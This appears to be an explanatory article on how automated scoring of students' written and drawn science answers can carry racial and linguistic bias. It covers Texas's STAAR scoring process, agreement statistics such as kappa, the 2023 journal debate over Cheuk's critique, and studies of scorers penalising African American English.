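# Racial and linguistic bias in machine scoring of students' written science answers

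## How machines score written science answers, and what bias means here

Machine scoring uses software to assign points to constructed responses, which are answers that students write in their own words. Most of this software is trained on answers that people have already scored, and it learns to predict the score a person would give a new answer. Critics argue that these systems reward the wording and reasoning of White, fluent English-speaking students and give lower scores to equally good science expressed in other words.

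### Why science tests ask for writing

American science tests long relied on multiple-choice questions, most of which check whether a student knows a fact, according to the National Research Council's *Developing Assessments for the Next Generation Science Standards* (2014), a plan for testing a new set of national goals for school science. Under the Next Generation Science Standards (NGSS), students should use what they know to analyse data, construct explanations and defend an argument with evidence, and multiple-choice questions give little evidence of whether they can. OpenSciEd's *Have all 50 states adopted NGSS?* counts 44 states, with 71% of US students, whose own standards show the influence of the NGSS and the framework behind them.

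People who score written answers differ in how they apply the same criteria. Having a second person score each answer reduces this inconsistency but adds time and cost. The National Research Council therefore suggested automated scoring wherever it would work.

Texas has not adopted the standards, but a redesign of its state tests multiplied the number of constructed-response questions six or seven times. The state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year, once software did the first round of scoring, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). Such savings depend on how many students answer each question, because developers usually train a separate model for every question. The National Academies' *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022), a study of costs in the main national survey of student achievement, estimated that machine scoring usually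 breaks even at around 30,000 answers per question.

### One answer, step by step

In spring 2026 Texas showed its eighth-graders a table about four female mice that lived near a beach of tan sand. The black mouse and the white mouse each died at two months and had no offspring. The tan-and-black mouse lived four months and had three young in her first litter. The tan mouse lived eight months and had eleven. Students had to say which fur colour made mice most fit for reproductive success, and why.

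The Texas Education Agency's *Middle School Science Short Constructed-Response Scoring Guide* (2026) includes the rubric, the written rules for earning each score. An answer earns one point for naming the tan mouse and one point for explaining that the mouse can blend into its surroundings.

The guide reproduces real answers with their original spelling. One student wrote that tan fur "helps them camoflauge in the tan-colored sand" and earned 2 points. Another named the tan mice and wrote that their colour helps them survive where they live, but earned only 1 point because the scorers judged this explanation too vague. A third chose the tan mouse for her long life and large litter, both listed in the table, and also earned 1 point because the student never mentioned blending in.

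The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes how machine scoring is set up for STAAR, the state's testing programme. Students first answer new questions in a trial that does not affect their results. Educators score a selection of the trial answers together and agree on clear examples of each score. Human scorers study those examples, practise, and must pass a qualifying set before marking answers that count.

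Developers then train the scoring engine on trial answers and their human scores. To build its system, Texas gathered 3,000 answers that had gone through two rounds of human scoring, The Texas Tribune reported. The agency next tests the engine on human-scored answers that the engine has not yet processed. The engine passes if its scores match those of human scorers as often as the human scorers' match one another's, and if its proportions of zeros, ones and twos are similar to theirs.

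In the live test, the engine scores every English-language answer first. At least a quarter of the answers also go to a human scorer, as do any that the engine flags as borderline or odd, for instance because their vocabulary does not overlap with that of the training answers. If a person scores an answer, the human score stands. Texas began scoring this way in December 2023 and still did in September 2026, according to The Texas Tribune.

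### Trained scorers and prompted language models

The Texas engine is a trained scorer, a model that learns to score from answers people have already scored. Older trained scorers turn each answer into a list of features, such as the words it contains, and use statistical methods to link those features to human scores. Many newer ones start from a language model like BERT, which Google released in 2018 after training it to fill in missing words in a large body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on scored answers. For each mouse answer, the model produces a probability for each of the scores 0, 1 and 2, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers when the prediction differs from the human score. After enough answers, the model predicts a 2 for wording that resembles the 2-point answers. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language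 Learners in Automatic Scoring*, fine-tuned BERT in this way for 21 questions from California's eighth-grade science test.

This calculation need not use the rubric at all. The Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* points out that human scorers are supposed to match an answer against the rubric, whereas machines typically work from the human scores. A trained machine may give the camouflage answer a 2 because "sand" and "predators" appeared often in high-scoring answers. Anything it has learned about the rubric came from the scores people gave.

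Developers can instead prompt a general large language model, the kind behind chatbots, by giving it the question, the rubric and the student's answer and asking for a score. The model isn't trained on that particular question, so developers avoid most of the expense of hand-scoring thousands of answers, although someone still needs a scored sample to check the results against. Here the rubric's wording can affect the score, as can any associations the model formed in its general training, including any between polished prose and correct content. The accuracy of current models varies with the model, the prompt and the question.

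Either kind of system can score holistically, giving the whole answer one score, or analytically, scoring separate parts and combining them. An analytic scorer for the mouse question would decide whether the answer names the tan mouse and whether it explains that she blends in, then add the two results. Texas describes its scoring as holistic, though this rubric could easily be split into two parts.

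The choice between analytic and holistic scoring can affect accuracy. Jescovitch, Scott and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Machine Learning Performance Using Analytic and Holistic Coding Approaches*, trained models both ways on four university physiology questions, with about 700 answers to each. The two approaches performed similarly on two simpler questions, about one kind of ion moving into or out of a cell. On two harder questions, which involved two kinds of ion, machine scores agreed more closely with human scores when the scoring was analytic. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, was higher by 0.043 and 0.117. Four questions are too few to establish which approach is more accurate in general. Analytic scoring also has a practical use in looking for bias, because it shows which idea the machine failed to credit.

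### Agreement with human scores

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of answers to which human and machine give the same score. It flatters the machine when one score is very common: if 80% of answers deserve a 0, a program that gives everybody 0 is right 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

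A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally, so giving a 0 to a 2-point answer is no worse than giving it a 1. Quadratic weighted kappa, a common yardstick in automated scoring, penalises each disagreement by the square of its size:

κw = 1 − Σ(w × O) / Σ(w × E), where w = (h − m)² / (k − 1)²

Here h is the human score, m is the machine score and k is the number of possible scores. O is the number of answers that received a given pair of scores, and E is the number expected by chance, given how often the human and the machine each use every score. The sums run over all pairs of scores. With scores of 0, 1 and 2, a one-point difference has a weight of 1/4 and a two-point difference has a weight of 1.

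Take an invented set of 100 answers:

| | Machine gives 0 | Machine gives 1 | Machine gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human gives 0 | 34 | 6 | 0 |
| Human gives 1 | 6 | 30 | 4 |
| Human gives 2 | 0 | 4 | 16 |

The human and the machine agree on 80 of the 100 answers. They would agree on 36 by chance, so plain kappa is (0.80 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.69. All 20 disagreements are by one point. Their weighted total is 5, compared with 28 expected by chance, so quadratic weighted kappa is 1 − 5/28, or about 0.82.

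The machine scored ten of these answers too low and ten too high. Suppose that 15 of the 100 students are still learning English, and that they wrote all ten of the answers that were scored too low. Neither kappa would change. Detecting this problem requires separate figures for each group, which can be computed in more than one way.

### Score gaps, copied bias and added bias

A test's construct is the knowledge or skill it is meant to measure. For the mouse question, the construct is roughly an understanding of how fur colour affects survival and reproduction. Construct-irrelevant variance is any difference in scores that comes from something else, such as spelling. According to *Educational Measurement* (2026), the handbook of the National Council on Measurement in Education, a fair test draws out as much information as possible about the construct, regardless of the test taker's irrelevant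 characteristics.

In *The Influence of Variance in Learner Answers on Automatic Content Scoring*, Horbach and Zesch (2019) separate variation in learners' ideas from variation in how learners express the same idea, through word choice or spelling. A science score should depend on the ideas. One Texas student earned both points without using "blend" or "camouflage", by writing that mice of the other colours "were easier to be spotted by predators". A machine that required those keywords would have missed this correct explanation.

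Knowledge of science is hard to separate from skill with language. The National Research Council noted that any test of content is to some extent also a test of the language it is in, and scientific language is specialised enough that it can confuse even native English speakers who haven't been taught it. People disagree about how much of that language is part of what the test is meant to measure, and therefore about whether a point lost over language is bias or a fair result.

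People who argue about machine scoring also tend to confuse three things: a gap in scores, a bias the machine copied, and a bias the machine added.

A score gap is the difference between two groups' average scores. As the National Research Council stressed, a gap alone is not evidence of biased scoring, because it may reflect real differences in what students have learned, and those differences may come from unequal teaching and resources. The *California Science Test Practice Test Scoring Guide*, from the state's testing programme, CAASPP, includes "I don't know; I was never taught this" among its sample zero-point answers. Zero is the right score for that answer. If the schools that serve one group skip the topic more often, a gap will appear even when every answer is scored correctly, and closing it will require changes in teaching.

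Copied bias comes from the human scores used to train the machine. Suppose human scorers tend to take ungrammatical phrasing as a sign of vague thinking, and give 1 to some answers that deserve 2. A machine trained on their scores will learn to do the same. This will not lower its kappa, and may even raise it, because kappa measures how well the machine matches the human scores, mistakes included.

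Added bias is error that the human scores did not contain. For example, a model's training data may include so few examples of some phrasing that the model misses a correct idea that human scorers credited. When the gap between groups is larger in the machine's scores than in the human scores, researchers call this bias amplification. Machine scoring can also shrink the gap.

Suppose one group's answers deserve 1.2 points on average and another's deserve 1.0. If human scorers give them 1.2 and 0.9, human bias has widened the gap from 0.2 to 0.3 points. A machine that also gives 1.2 and 0.9 copies that bias, while one that gives 1.2 and 0.8 adds another 0.1 points to the gap.

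In real studies, researchers don't know what average score each group deserved. They normally have only the human and machine scores, and comparing these can reveal bias the machine added but not bias it copied from the human scorers. Guo and colleagues made this comparison for students still learning English and their classmates. On the questions with the most data, the median gap between the two groups was 0.539 points on the 0-to-2 scale in the human scores and 0.543 in the scores from models trained on the natural mix of students, a difference well within chance. This is good evidence that these models added little or nothing to the average gap. The comparison can't show whether the students deserved a gap of 0.539, which is why the National Academies want testing bodies to examine human scorers for bias too.

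### English learners and race

An English learner is a student whom a school has classified as still learning English. California sorts students into seven language categories, and Guo and colleagues merged five of them into two groups. The English learner group, about 15% of the students, contained those the state currently classifies as English learners, including adults. The comparison group contained students who speak only English, students who were fluent when first assessed, and former English learners whom schools had reclassified as fluent. Guo and colleagues left out students whose status was undetermined or unknown.

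Students leave the English learner category as their English improves, so it always consists of students who are still learning English. Some gap is therefore likely on a test that requires writing in English, however well schools teach, and the students who have made the most progress are counted in the other group.

Race and English-learner status overlap but are not the same. Many English learners in the United States are Latino or Asian, but most Latino students are not English learners, and some English learners are White. California would normally classify a Black student who grew up with African American English, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, as "English Only". If a machine marked down answers in that variety, the lower scores would reduce the fluent group's average and make the gap between fluent students and English learners look smaller.

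## How a rubric decides which ways of explaining science count

Before any student answers, whoever writes the rubric decides what a good explanation must contain. Cheuk (2021) argued in *Can AI be Racist?* that racial bias in machine scoring starts with that decision. Two years later, a related dispute began in the *Journal of Research in Science Teaching* over software that scored students' drawings.

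### Cheuk's argument

Tina Cheuk, an immigrant and former English learner, wrote that her background helps her notice linguistic bias that others might miss. Her essay draws on raciolinguistics, the study of how ideas about race and language shape each other. *Ethical Dilemmas in Current Uses of AI in Science Education* (Gouvea, 2024) reviews the essay and the dispute that followed.

In Cheuk's account, test developers define success narrowly, by the norms of White academic discourse, so ways of speaking and writing that are common among racially minoritised students look less proficient. People score answers by that definition, and the machine learns it from their scores. The machine is also more likely than a human reader to class an answer containing an unexpected phrase as irrelevant or wrong, because a statistical algorithm can't use context to make sense of the phrase. The scores then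 influence human judgement, because people who keep seeing certain kinds of language at the bottom of the scale come to see that language as a sign of weak science.

The essay's subtitle refers to "color-evasiveness", the habit of ignoring race, as though a procedure that never mentions race must affect every racial group alike. Some scholars prefer the word to "color-blindness" because it implies that people are avoiding something they could see. A color-evasive study of machine scoring would report one agreement figure for all students without showing which students' answers were scored wrongly.

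Gouvea reports three proposals from Cheuk. Researchers should adopt a standard way of documenting which students supplied a dataset and how results differ between groups. They should develop theory about how science assessments relate to racial and linguistic bias. They should also include critical scholars on research teams and build intersectionality, meaning attention to how race, language and other sources of disadvantage combine, into machine learning practice. Developers could start the documentation at once, but the other two proposals need longer-term work. Cheuk warned that without a critical stance, "educators risk being complicit in the work these machines do".

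### Norms of wording and norms of reasoning

A real rubric helps make the abstract phrase "white academic discourse" concrete. In *Applying machine learning to automatically assess scientific models* (Zhai, He and Krajcik, 2022), the study that set off the journal dispute, middle-school students watched a video of red dye spreading through water at three temperatures. They drew what the particles were doing and described their drawings in writing. The description earned credit only if it conveyed that water and dye particles move faster when the water is hotter.

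One student wrote that the drawing showed "how fast the color is coming off of the M&M" at different water temperatures. This answer scored 0 because it did not describe how temperature affects the motion of particles. The same student's drawing scored 1 point out of 2. It showed both kinds of particle and how their motion spread from cold water to hot, but all the arrows pointed the same way, whereas real particles move at random. The published rubric's criteria for full marks are the right speeds at the three temperatures, a key to the particles and a key to their motion. Random motion is not among them, so the scorers seem to have added that expectation themselves.

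Suppose a student answers the same question in African American English, "When the water hot, the water and dye particles be moving faster." This answer fully meets the rubric, so a scorer who marks it down is applying a norm of wording that the rubric does not contain. Suppose another student writes, "Hot water makes the tiny bits of water and colour jump around more." This answer expresses the idea without the technical term "particles". A careful human scorer should credit it, but a machine trained on high-scoring answers that nearly all contain the term may not.

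A third student might write, "It's like my grandmother's hibiscus tea. She uses hot water because the red comes out quicker." This answer is true and relevant, and it connects the lesson to the student's home. It would still earn 0 in any dialect because it doesn't mention particles. The rubric applies a conceptual norm, counting an unseen mechanism as an explanation but not an observed pattern or a comparison.

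Rubrics can also favour one form of argument. The Texas student who chose the tan mouse for her long life and large litter argued from the data in the table, but lost a point for leaving out the mechanism, camouflage. Many science rubrics call for a claim, then evidence, then reasoning that explicitly connects the two. A student who tells the story of one mouse and lets the reader draw the conclusion may understand selection well but leave out that explicit connection.

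A student departs furthest from the expected answer by questioning the category itself. Watkins, in *Pedagogical Responsibility in the Age of AI*, recorded a class of future science teachers discussing Cheuk's essay in spring 2024. One of them recalled a boy named Jonathan, from an earlier reading, who had asked why the sun counts as nonliving and gave reasons for thinking otherwise. She expected machine scoring to miss reasoning like his. A classmate raised the much simpler case of a student who mixes two languages in otherwise correct work. Better software might well handle the mixed languages, but it would not by itself earn Jonathan a point, because he disagrees with the answer key.

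### Which steps evidence can test

Researchers can test most of Cheuk's argument. To find out whether human scorers carry norms of wording into the training data, they can ask scorers to grade answers that express the same science in different words, as several teams have done. They can also run those answers through a scoring machine. To test whether machine scores then influence human judgement, they could show the scores to some teachers and not others, and ask both groups to judge new answers. The journal dispute produced no such experiment, so this last step remains a plausible conjecture.

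The claim about how developers define success is different because it is partly a value judgement. Researchers can establish that a rubric gives the hibiscus answer 0 and count how often such answers come from one group of students, but whether the answer should earn any credit depends on what the test is for.

The evidence is mixed on whether machines misread unexpected wording. *NLP‐enabled automated assessment of scientific explanations* reports on PyrEval, a program that gave feedback on essays in which 307 eighth-graders explained their roller-coaster designs. Compared with manual assessment, the program did not penalise essays with features such as subject-verb disagreement. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (2026) found the reverse in physics, as its title indicates. Taken without qualification, Cheuk's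 claim that algorithms cannot use context was already too strong in 2021, since models such as BERT interpret each word using the words around it. The weaker claim that some systems misjudge good science in unfamiliar wording remains plausible.

### Scoring what students draw

Zhai, He and Krajcik thought their work would help the students Cheuk worried about, because drawing takes less English than writing and, in their view, depends less on cultural background. But drawings take a long time to score, and the researchers argued that teachers avoid setting such tasks when they can't give timely feedback. They expected automated scoring to let more students show what they know in more than one way.

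The team wrote six tasks on one NGSS goal, about temperature and the motion of particles, and drew a random sample of 1,050 students from a free website with more than 40,000 registered users. Pairs of experts practised with the rubrics until their agreement reached a kappa of 0.75, then scored the answers. The team trained an image-recognition network on four-fifths of the drawings. The network slides small filters across a picture to detect edges and colours, then combines these, layer by layer, into larger patterns. The team trained a separate set of algorithms to score the written descriptions.

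The network's scores for drawings it had not yet processed agreed with the human scores at kappas of 0.64 to 0.82, depending on the task. For the written descriptions, kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.87. These values conventionally count as substantial to almost perfect agreement, and Zhai and colleagues called them robust evidence that the approach is usable.

High overall agreement can hide a complete failure on rare answers. On one written question, the machine matched the human score 89% of the time but identified none of the answers at the rarest of the three score levels, which made up 3% of the total. A developer who looks only at overall agreement is unlikely to notice when the machine misses a way of explaining that is rare in the training data.

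The researchers also compared misscored drawings with nearly identical ones that the machine had scored correctly, to find out what caused the errors. In the misscored drawings, one student had reversed the arrows, and another had added handwriting and an extra label. Others had drawn particles of uneven size, stacked the hot and cold states vertically when most students put them side by side, or sketched the cups. The researchers judged that the two students in each pair had the same understanding. They call this analysis exploratory, which is fair, since they were inferring the causes of the errors from pairs of drawings.

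Nothing on that list has an obvious connection with race, and only the labels have much to do with language. The misscored drawings were all unusual. To establish racial bias, a study would have to show that racially minoritised students or English learners produce unusual drawings more often, or that the machine treats theirs worse. This study couldn't address either question because the researchers, to protect privacy, had no access to students' demographic information. They recommended that later studies look at how student characteristics relate to machine scoring. The study is an awkward case for the idea of color-evasiveness because it left race out to protect students' privacy, a reason most parents would endorse.

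Zhai and colleagues then raised the possibility of constraining the tasks "to reduce the diversity of student responses". Students might, for instance, draw in fixed positions and choose from ready-made labels. In the same passage, they warned that this could contradict the NGSS reforms, which aim to give students the freedom to show what they can do with their knowledge, and concluded that neither tightening nor loosening the tasks would resolve the issue. Gouvea reports the suggestion without the warning, which makes Zhai and colleagues sound more cavalier than they were.

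Image-reading chatbots later offered a way to score drawings without training a network for each task. *NERIF* describes giving GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, the scoring rubric and some instructional notes, and having it sort 900 drawings from six tasks into three levels. This method gives the model the rubric directly, along with whatever norms the rubric's writers built into it.

### The exchange of 2023

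Li, Reigh, He and Miller objected in a commentary, *Can we and should we use artificial intelligence for formative assessment in science?* Peng He had also co-written the study it criticised. According to Gouvea, the four treated the machine's trouble with unusual drawings as an instance of the bias that Cheuk had described.

Its main point concerns formative assessment, which means finding out what students think during a course to decide what to teach next. Unusual answers are often the most valuable for that purpose. A teacher who reads the answer about hibiscus tea can ask what the hot water is doing to the red color, and build the lesson from there. If a machine just returns a 0, the teacher loses the information needed to do this. Li and her co-authors also rejected the premise that teachers won't set complex tasks without automated help. They argued that working out what students mean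 is central to teaching and that teachers should not outsource it.

Later work supports part of this worry. Haudek and Zhai (2024), in *Examining the Effect of Assessment Construct Characteristics on Machine Learning Scoring*, trained models for 17 tasks on scientific argument. Agreement with human scores averaged a kappa of 0.60, ranging from 0.38 to 0.89, and was lower on tasks that were more complex or more diverse in what they assessed. The reforms are meant to encourage such tasks. "Diverse" here describes the tasks rather than the students, so the result is not evidence about race.

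*Culturally and linguistically "Blind" or Biased?* by Li, Miller and He compared an image network's scores with experienced teachers' scores for drawings by English learners in elementary school. Agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.326. The network tended to give middling scores, while the teachers used more of the scale. The sample was small, and low agreement for English learners can't by itself show bias against them, because the network might score other students' drawings just as poorly. But the result does show that the agreement found in the 2022 study may not hold for other students and tasks.

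Zhai and Nehm (2023), replying in *AI and formative assessment*, agreed that equity needs more study but pointed out that the criticisms apply to almost all assessments, since a teacher with a rubric can also miss a good idea in an unfamiliar form. They argued that a machine's score is not the whole of formative assessment, because a teacher can use it as one piece of information and still talk to the student. They also argued that anyone who alleges bias should test for it, and that a machine that saves time and accepts drawings as well as prose might make classrooms fairer.

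This is a good answer to the claim that machine scoring must be biased. It is a weaker defence of any particular system, because claims of fairness also need empirical testing, and the 2022 study had no data to test for either bias or fairness. Watkins objects to the paper's subtitle, "The train has left the station", arguing that talk of inevitability denies teachers their right to decide whether to use such tools, as well as how.

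In *Bias, bias everywhere*, which closed the exchange, Christina Krist and Marcus Kubsch saw "huge risks", particularly for marginalised students, alongside "huge potential". With Joshua Rosenberg, they had already suggested where that potential might lie, in a framework that Gouvea also reviews. They argued that training a machine to copy human scores produces only more scores, takes a lot of human labour and risks devaluing unconventional work. They preferred unsupervised methods, which look for patterns in students' work without being given the right scores. Such a method might group the hibiscus tea with other comparisons from home, showing researchers a kind of answer that their rubric did not cover.

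### "Pseudo AI bias"

In *Pseudo AI Bias*, Zhai and Krajcik (2022) criticise how people use the word "bias", which they define as a systematic deviation from the truth that favours or disfavours someone. They argue that much of what the literature calls AI bias doesn't meet this definition, and they sort these cases into three types. People misunderstand what bias is, use a system in a way it wasn't built for, or expect it to settle questions on which humans disagree.

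Zhai and Krajcik's example of misunderstanding is photo software that tagged two Black people as gorillas in 2015. They call this deplorable but say that a single case cannot show that the errors happen systematically to one group. Similarly, they argue that when a system favours one group more often than another, the difference is not evidence of bias until somebody compares the system's decisions with the truth. They think false alarms do damage because fear of AI may keep away the people who already benefit least from new technology.

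Zhai and Krajcik also respond to Cheuk, who had imagined someone asking a system trained in English "Have you eaten?", a greeting in Chinese, and the system replying that it hadn't. They accept the example but blame the user, who they say should know what language and conventions the system was trained on.

That reasoning is a poor fit for a test, though it may do for somebody chatting with a machine. An eighth-grader does not choose the scoring engine and cannot find out whose answers trained it. If anybody misused the system, the agency that adopted it did, but blaming the agency instead of the software doesn't restore the student's lost point. Zhai and Krajcik themselves write that biases in AI reflect human perspectives and errors, which is close to what Cheuk says about rubrics and scorers.

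Another of Zhai and Krajcik's examples is a widely used American medical system that predicted patients' risk from their past medical costs. Black patients tended to be sicker than White patients with the same risk score, because costs reflect what people can afford as well as how ill they are. Obermeyer and colleagues, who found the problem, traced it to the choice of what to train on and showed that changing this reduced the bias. This counts against Zhai and Krajcik's view that it is pseudo-bias, caused by doctors misreading a cost score as a health score. Similarly, developers of machine scoring want to predict students' understanding of science but train on human scores, which may partly reflect how polished the writing is.

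### Is scientific language part of what the test measures?

Much of the disagreement comes down to whether scientific language belongs to the construct.

There is a serious case for requiring scientific language in a rubric. Science is a collective activity, and Zhai and colleagues observe that a person who builds a model must express it in a form the community can understand. Technical terms also mark distinctions that everyday words blur. "The heat spreads the colour" might mean that particles move faster, or that heat is a substance that carries the dye along, and a scorer can't tell which. Students who never learn the shared language will have trouble in every later course that assumes it, and if a rubric stops requiring it, their teachers might not notice the problem.

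The argument against crediting technical language is that students can use it without understanding the science, or understand the science without using it, and most science tests are meant to measure understanding. *NLP-Enabled Automated Assessment of Scientific Explanations* calls it especially problematic to mark down unconventional grammar when the purpose is to assess science and not English. Zhai and colleagues concede much of this. They say that writing a full explanation of the red dye takes a high level of writing proficiency, which could contaminate conclusions about what a student knows. In their data, scores for a drawing and for its description correlated only weakly to moderately, between 0.115 and 0.450. Some of that must come from the rubrics, which did not always look for the same idea in both. Still, a teacher with only the written scores would have ranked these students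 rather differently from one with only the drawing scores.

The dispute is easier to resolve if grammar and spelling, technical vocabulary, and scientific ideas are considered separately. There is almost no reason to count grammar and spelling as part of a science construct, and nobody in the exchange defended marking them. Technical vocabulary can reasonably count when the curriculum teaches the words and the rubric openly requires them. The red-dye rubric requires the idea of moving particles, so "tiny bits" should be enough. That idea is part of the construct because the NGSS goal behind the task names particle motion, so the hibiscus answer deserves its 0 as a measure of that goal. The 0 doesn't mean that the student knows nothing about diffusion, or that every test of diffusion should ask only about particles. Some researchers have since rewritten rubrics to give credit for a wider range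 of explanations.

### Does automation make an old problem worse?

The other disagreement is about what happens when a machine applies a rubric that people were already using. Zhai and Nehm see a flaw common to all assessment, but their critics think automation makes it worse.

For average scores, this can be measured. Guo and colleagues found that human and machine scores showed nearly the same gaps for English learners on the questions with the most data, which favours Zhai and Nehm. That result covers one test and one kind of trained scorer, and it doesn't break the students down by race.

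Besides the size of the gap, the critics are concerned that a single scoring model can repeat the same mistake in every school that uses it. Human scorers differ, so a student whom one teacher misreads may do better with the next. A teacher who no longer reads the answers also has fewer chances to discover that the rubric was too narrow. However, the realistic alternative to machine scoring may be a multiple-choice quiz, which gives students no room to explain anything in their own way. The 2023 exchange did not settle whether automatic scoring leads teachers to set more open tasks, but researchers could test this.

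The two sides now disagree less. In *Charting the Future of AI-supported Science Education*, Zhai and Crippen (2026) look back on the exchange and conclude that AI "is not a neutral tool" but part of a system that includes cultural values and power. They call for human oversight, equity audits, diverse training data and analytic rubrics.

The future teachers in Watkins's class disagreed about what human oversight should involve. One proposed letting the machine pass students and then reading the remaining answers himself, to catch any it had wrongly failed. Another thought this would take attention away from students who had passed without really understanding. A third wondered what would happen to a correct answer written in two languages if the machine failed it and the teacher never got round to reading it.

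## Bias in the human scores that machines learn from

A machine that learned to match every human score would also copy the biased ones. Amorim, Cançado and Veloso pointed out in *Automated Essay Scoring in the Presence of Biased Ratings* (2018) that nobody yet knew how far human scorers' bias affected automated essay scoring.

### What a model learns from marked-down answers

Suppose a test asks why a roller coaster speeds up on its way down. One student writes, "As the cart goes down, its potential energy changes into kinetic energy." Another writes, "As the cart go down, its potential energy change into kinetic energy." Both answers express the same science and deserve 2 points. The missing verb endings don't obscure the content, as *NLP‐enabled automated assessment of scientific explanations* argues about a very similar sentence.

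Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 answers, 100 of which are correct and written in the second style. The scorers mark 60 of these down to 1 point, give the other 40 the full 2 points, and score the remaining 900 answers fairly. Since correct answers in standard grammar always earn a 2, the model can predict the human scores better if it takes grammar into account. If it can't distinguish the 60 marked-down answers from the other 40, it will estimate that a correct answer in the second style has a 60% chance of a 1 and a 40% chance of a 2. If it then reports the more likely score, it gives all 100 answers a 1, including the 40 that the scorers gave full marks.

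Suppose three machines score a new set of 1,000 answers with the same make-up, and all three match the human scores on the other 900.

| Machine | Correct answers marked down for grammar | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Copies every human score | 60 of 100 | 100% |
| Always marks down the second style | 100 of 100 | 96% |
| Ignores grammar | 0 of 100 | 94% |

The only fair machine has the lowest agreement, and a developer who chose by agreement would reject it.

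If the scorers had marked down only 40 of the 100 answers, a 2 would have been the more likely score. A model that reports the more likely score would then give everyone full marks, which would remove the scorers' bias. It would agree with the scorers on 96% of answers, the same rate as the machine that marks down all 100.

A second human scorer is little help if both scorers share the same bias. They will agree with each other, and their agreement becomes the standard that the engine has to meet. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* states that consistency "offers no protection against systematic error".

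Comparing human and machine scores separately for each group doesn't solve this problem either. In *Machines Imitating Humans*, Nesbitt and Quesen recommend comparing the average human and machine scores within every group and flagging differences above a set threshold, such as a tenth of a standard deviation. But a machine that had copied biased human scores would pass this check, as Nesbitt and Quesen acknowledge.

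*NLP‐enabled automated assessment of scientific explanations* reports that Wilson and colleagues (2024) built models that agreed closely with human scorers. The models were more lenient towards students who were not English learners, as the human scorers had been. To establish that this leniency is a mistake, researchers need answers whose relative quality they already know, and the surest way to get these is to write the answers themselves.

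### An experiment inside a state writing exam

*Linguistic Discrimination in Writing Assessment* (Johnson and VanBrackle, 2012) studied a writing test in Georgia. From 1971, students at the state's public universities had to pass a one-hour essay exam to continue their studies. In 1974, 37% of students at the three predominantly Black colleges passed, compared with 71.4% across the university system. Critics called the exam racist. An African American official who had helped create it replied that colleges could use it to find and correct students' weaknesses.

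Johnson and VanBrackle took three essays from earlier years: one that had failed, one that had passed and one that had earned a high pass. They corrected the surface errors in each essay, then made three versions of it with eight new errors apiece. The first version had features of African American English, such as "hisself" and sentences without "is". The second had errors typical of people learning English as a second language, such as missing articles and wrong prepositions. The third had errors typical of standard English writers, such as misspellings and misplaced commas. Johnson and VanBrackle call all three kinds "errors" but note that linguists regard the first kind as regular features of a dialect.

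The exam's administrator added the nine essays to normal online scoring. The scorers, who all had graduate training in English, didn't know they were part of a study. After removing repeat ratings by the same person, Johnson and VanBrackle had 358 ratings. The table gives the odds of failing for the African American English version of each essay, divided by the odds for the other two versions.

| Original essay | Compared with standard English errors | Compared with second-language errors |
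|---|---|---|
| Failing | about 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Passing | 6.1 | 7.6 |
| High pass | 9.1 | 4.2 |

The ratio of 2.1 is calculated from other ratios that Johnson and VanBrackle report, and they do not list it among their statistically significant differences. The two versions it compares shared two of their eight errors, which may partly explain why it is smaller.

Johnson and VanBrackle describe an odds ratio of 6.1 as "6.1 times as likely to fail", which overstates the difference. If 10% of scorers failed the standard English version, an odds ratio of 6.1 would mean that about 40% failed the African American English version. That is still a very large difference for eight small changes to an essay.

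They also conclude that scorers were lenient towards second-language errors. Their figures support this relative to African American English, but are mixed relative to ordinary errors. Compared with the version containing ordinary errors, the second-language version had about half the odds of failing on the weakest essay but about twice the odds on the strongest.

The most obvious objection is that the African American English errors may simply have been more noticeable. The standard English errors included unnecessary commas and a sentence that ended with a preposition, which many readers would overlook. Johnson and VanBrackle reply that eight errors and about 45 ratings per essay make this explanation unlikely, but extra ratings only measure the scorers' reaction more precisely and don't show what caused it. Their better reply is that the second-language errors were also mostly grammatical,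 and the African American English version had higher odds of failing at all three levels.

This was a writing exam, so grammar could legitimately count. The instructions allowed scorers to fail an essay for "several serious grammatical errors" but did not say which errors were serious. A university can defend marking grammar more easily than it can defend penalising one dialect more heavily. The exam does not show how the same people would have scored a science answer with a rubric about energy or camouflage, but unconventional grammar can affect how people judge content as well as style. *NLP‐enabled automated assessment of scientific explanations* summarises work by Appelman and Schmierbach (2018), who found that readers rated news articles with many unconventional grammatical features as less informative and less credible.

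### Counting dialect features in real answers

An experiment with three essays can't show how large the penalty is across a whole test. To measure that, researchers need to know which students used African American English, and race is a poor guide because many Black students don't use it. Nesbitt and colleagues (2023) therefore built an index of African American English markers and used software to search for them in students' answers on a large-scale test, so that they could examine whether students who used these markers received lower scores.

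Nesbitt and Quesen describe this study as a way to detect a penalty. They don't report the result or say whether people or an engine assigned the scores, so their account is not evidence that human scorers penalise the dialect.

A similar count on Indiana's state writing test, covering 21,420 students, found that students who used more features of African American English scored slightly higher, not lower as expected, though the difference was too small to matter. Black students scored lower than White students on average, but their use of these features did not explain the gap.

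The result from Indiana's writing test is hard to reconcile with a penalty as large as the one found on Georgia's writing test, but it doesn't rule one out. The Indiana test's directions may have led students to avoid dialect, and the software may have miscounted dialect features. A simple count could also hide a penalty because longer essays give students more chances to use these features and tend to earn higher scores. The Georgia experiment avoided these problems by holding the rest of the essay constant, but it used only three essays and one group of scorers.

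### How science teachers read students' language

Some of the closest evidence on science comes from the University of Hamburg's *Physics teachers' assessment criteria*. Researchers asked 128 pupils to explain why an astronaut whose radio has failed can't hear a colleague shouting, but hears him faintly once their helmets touch. They classified each explanation separately for its physics and its language, then chose four with different combinations of the two.

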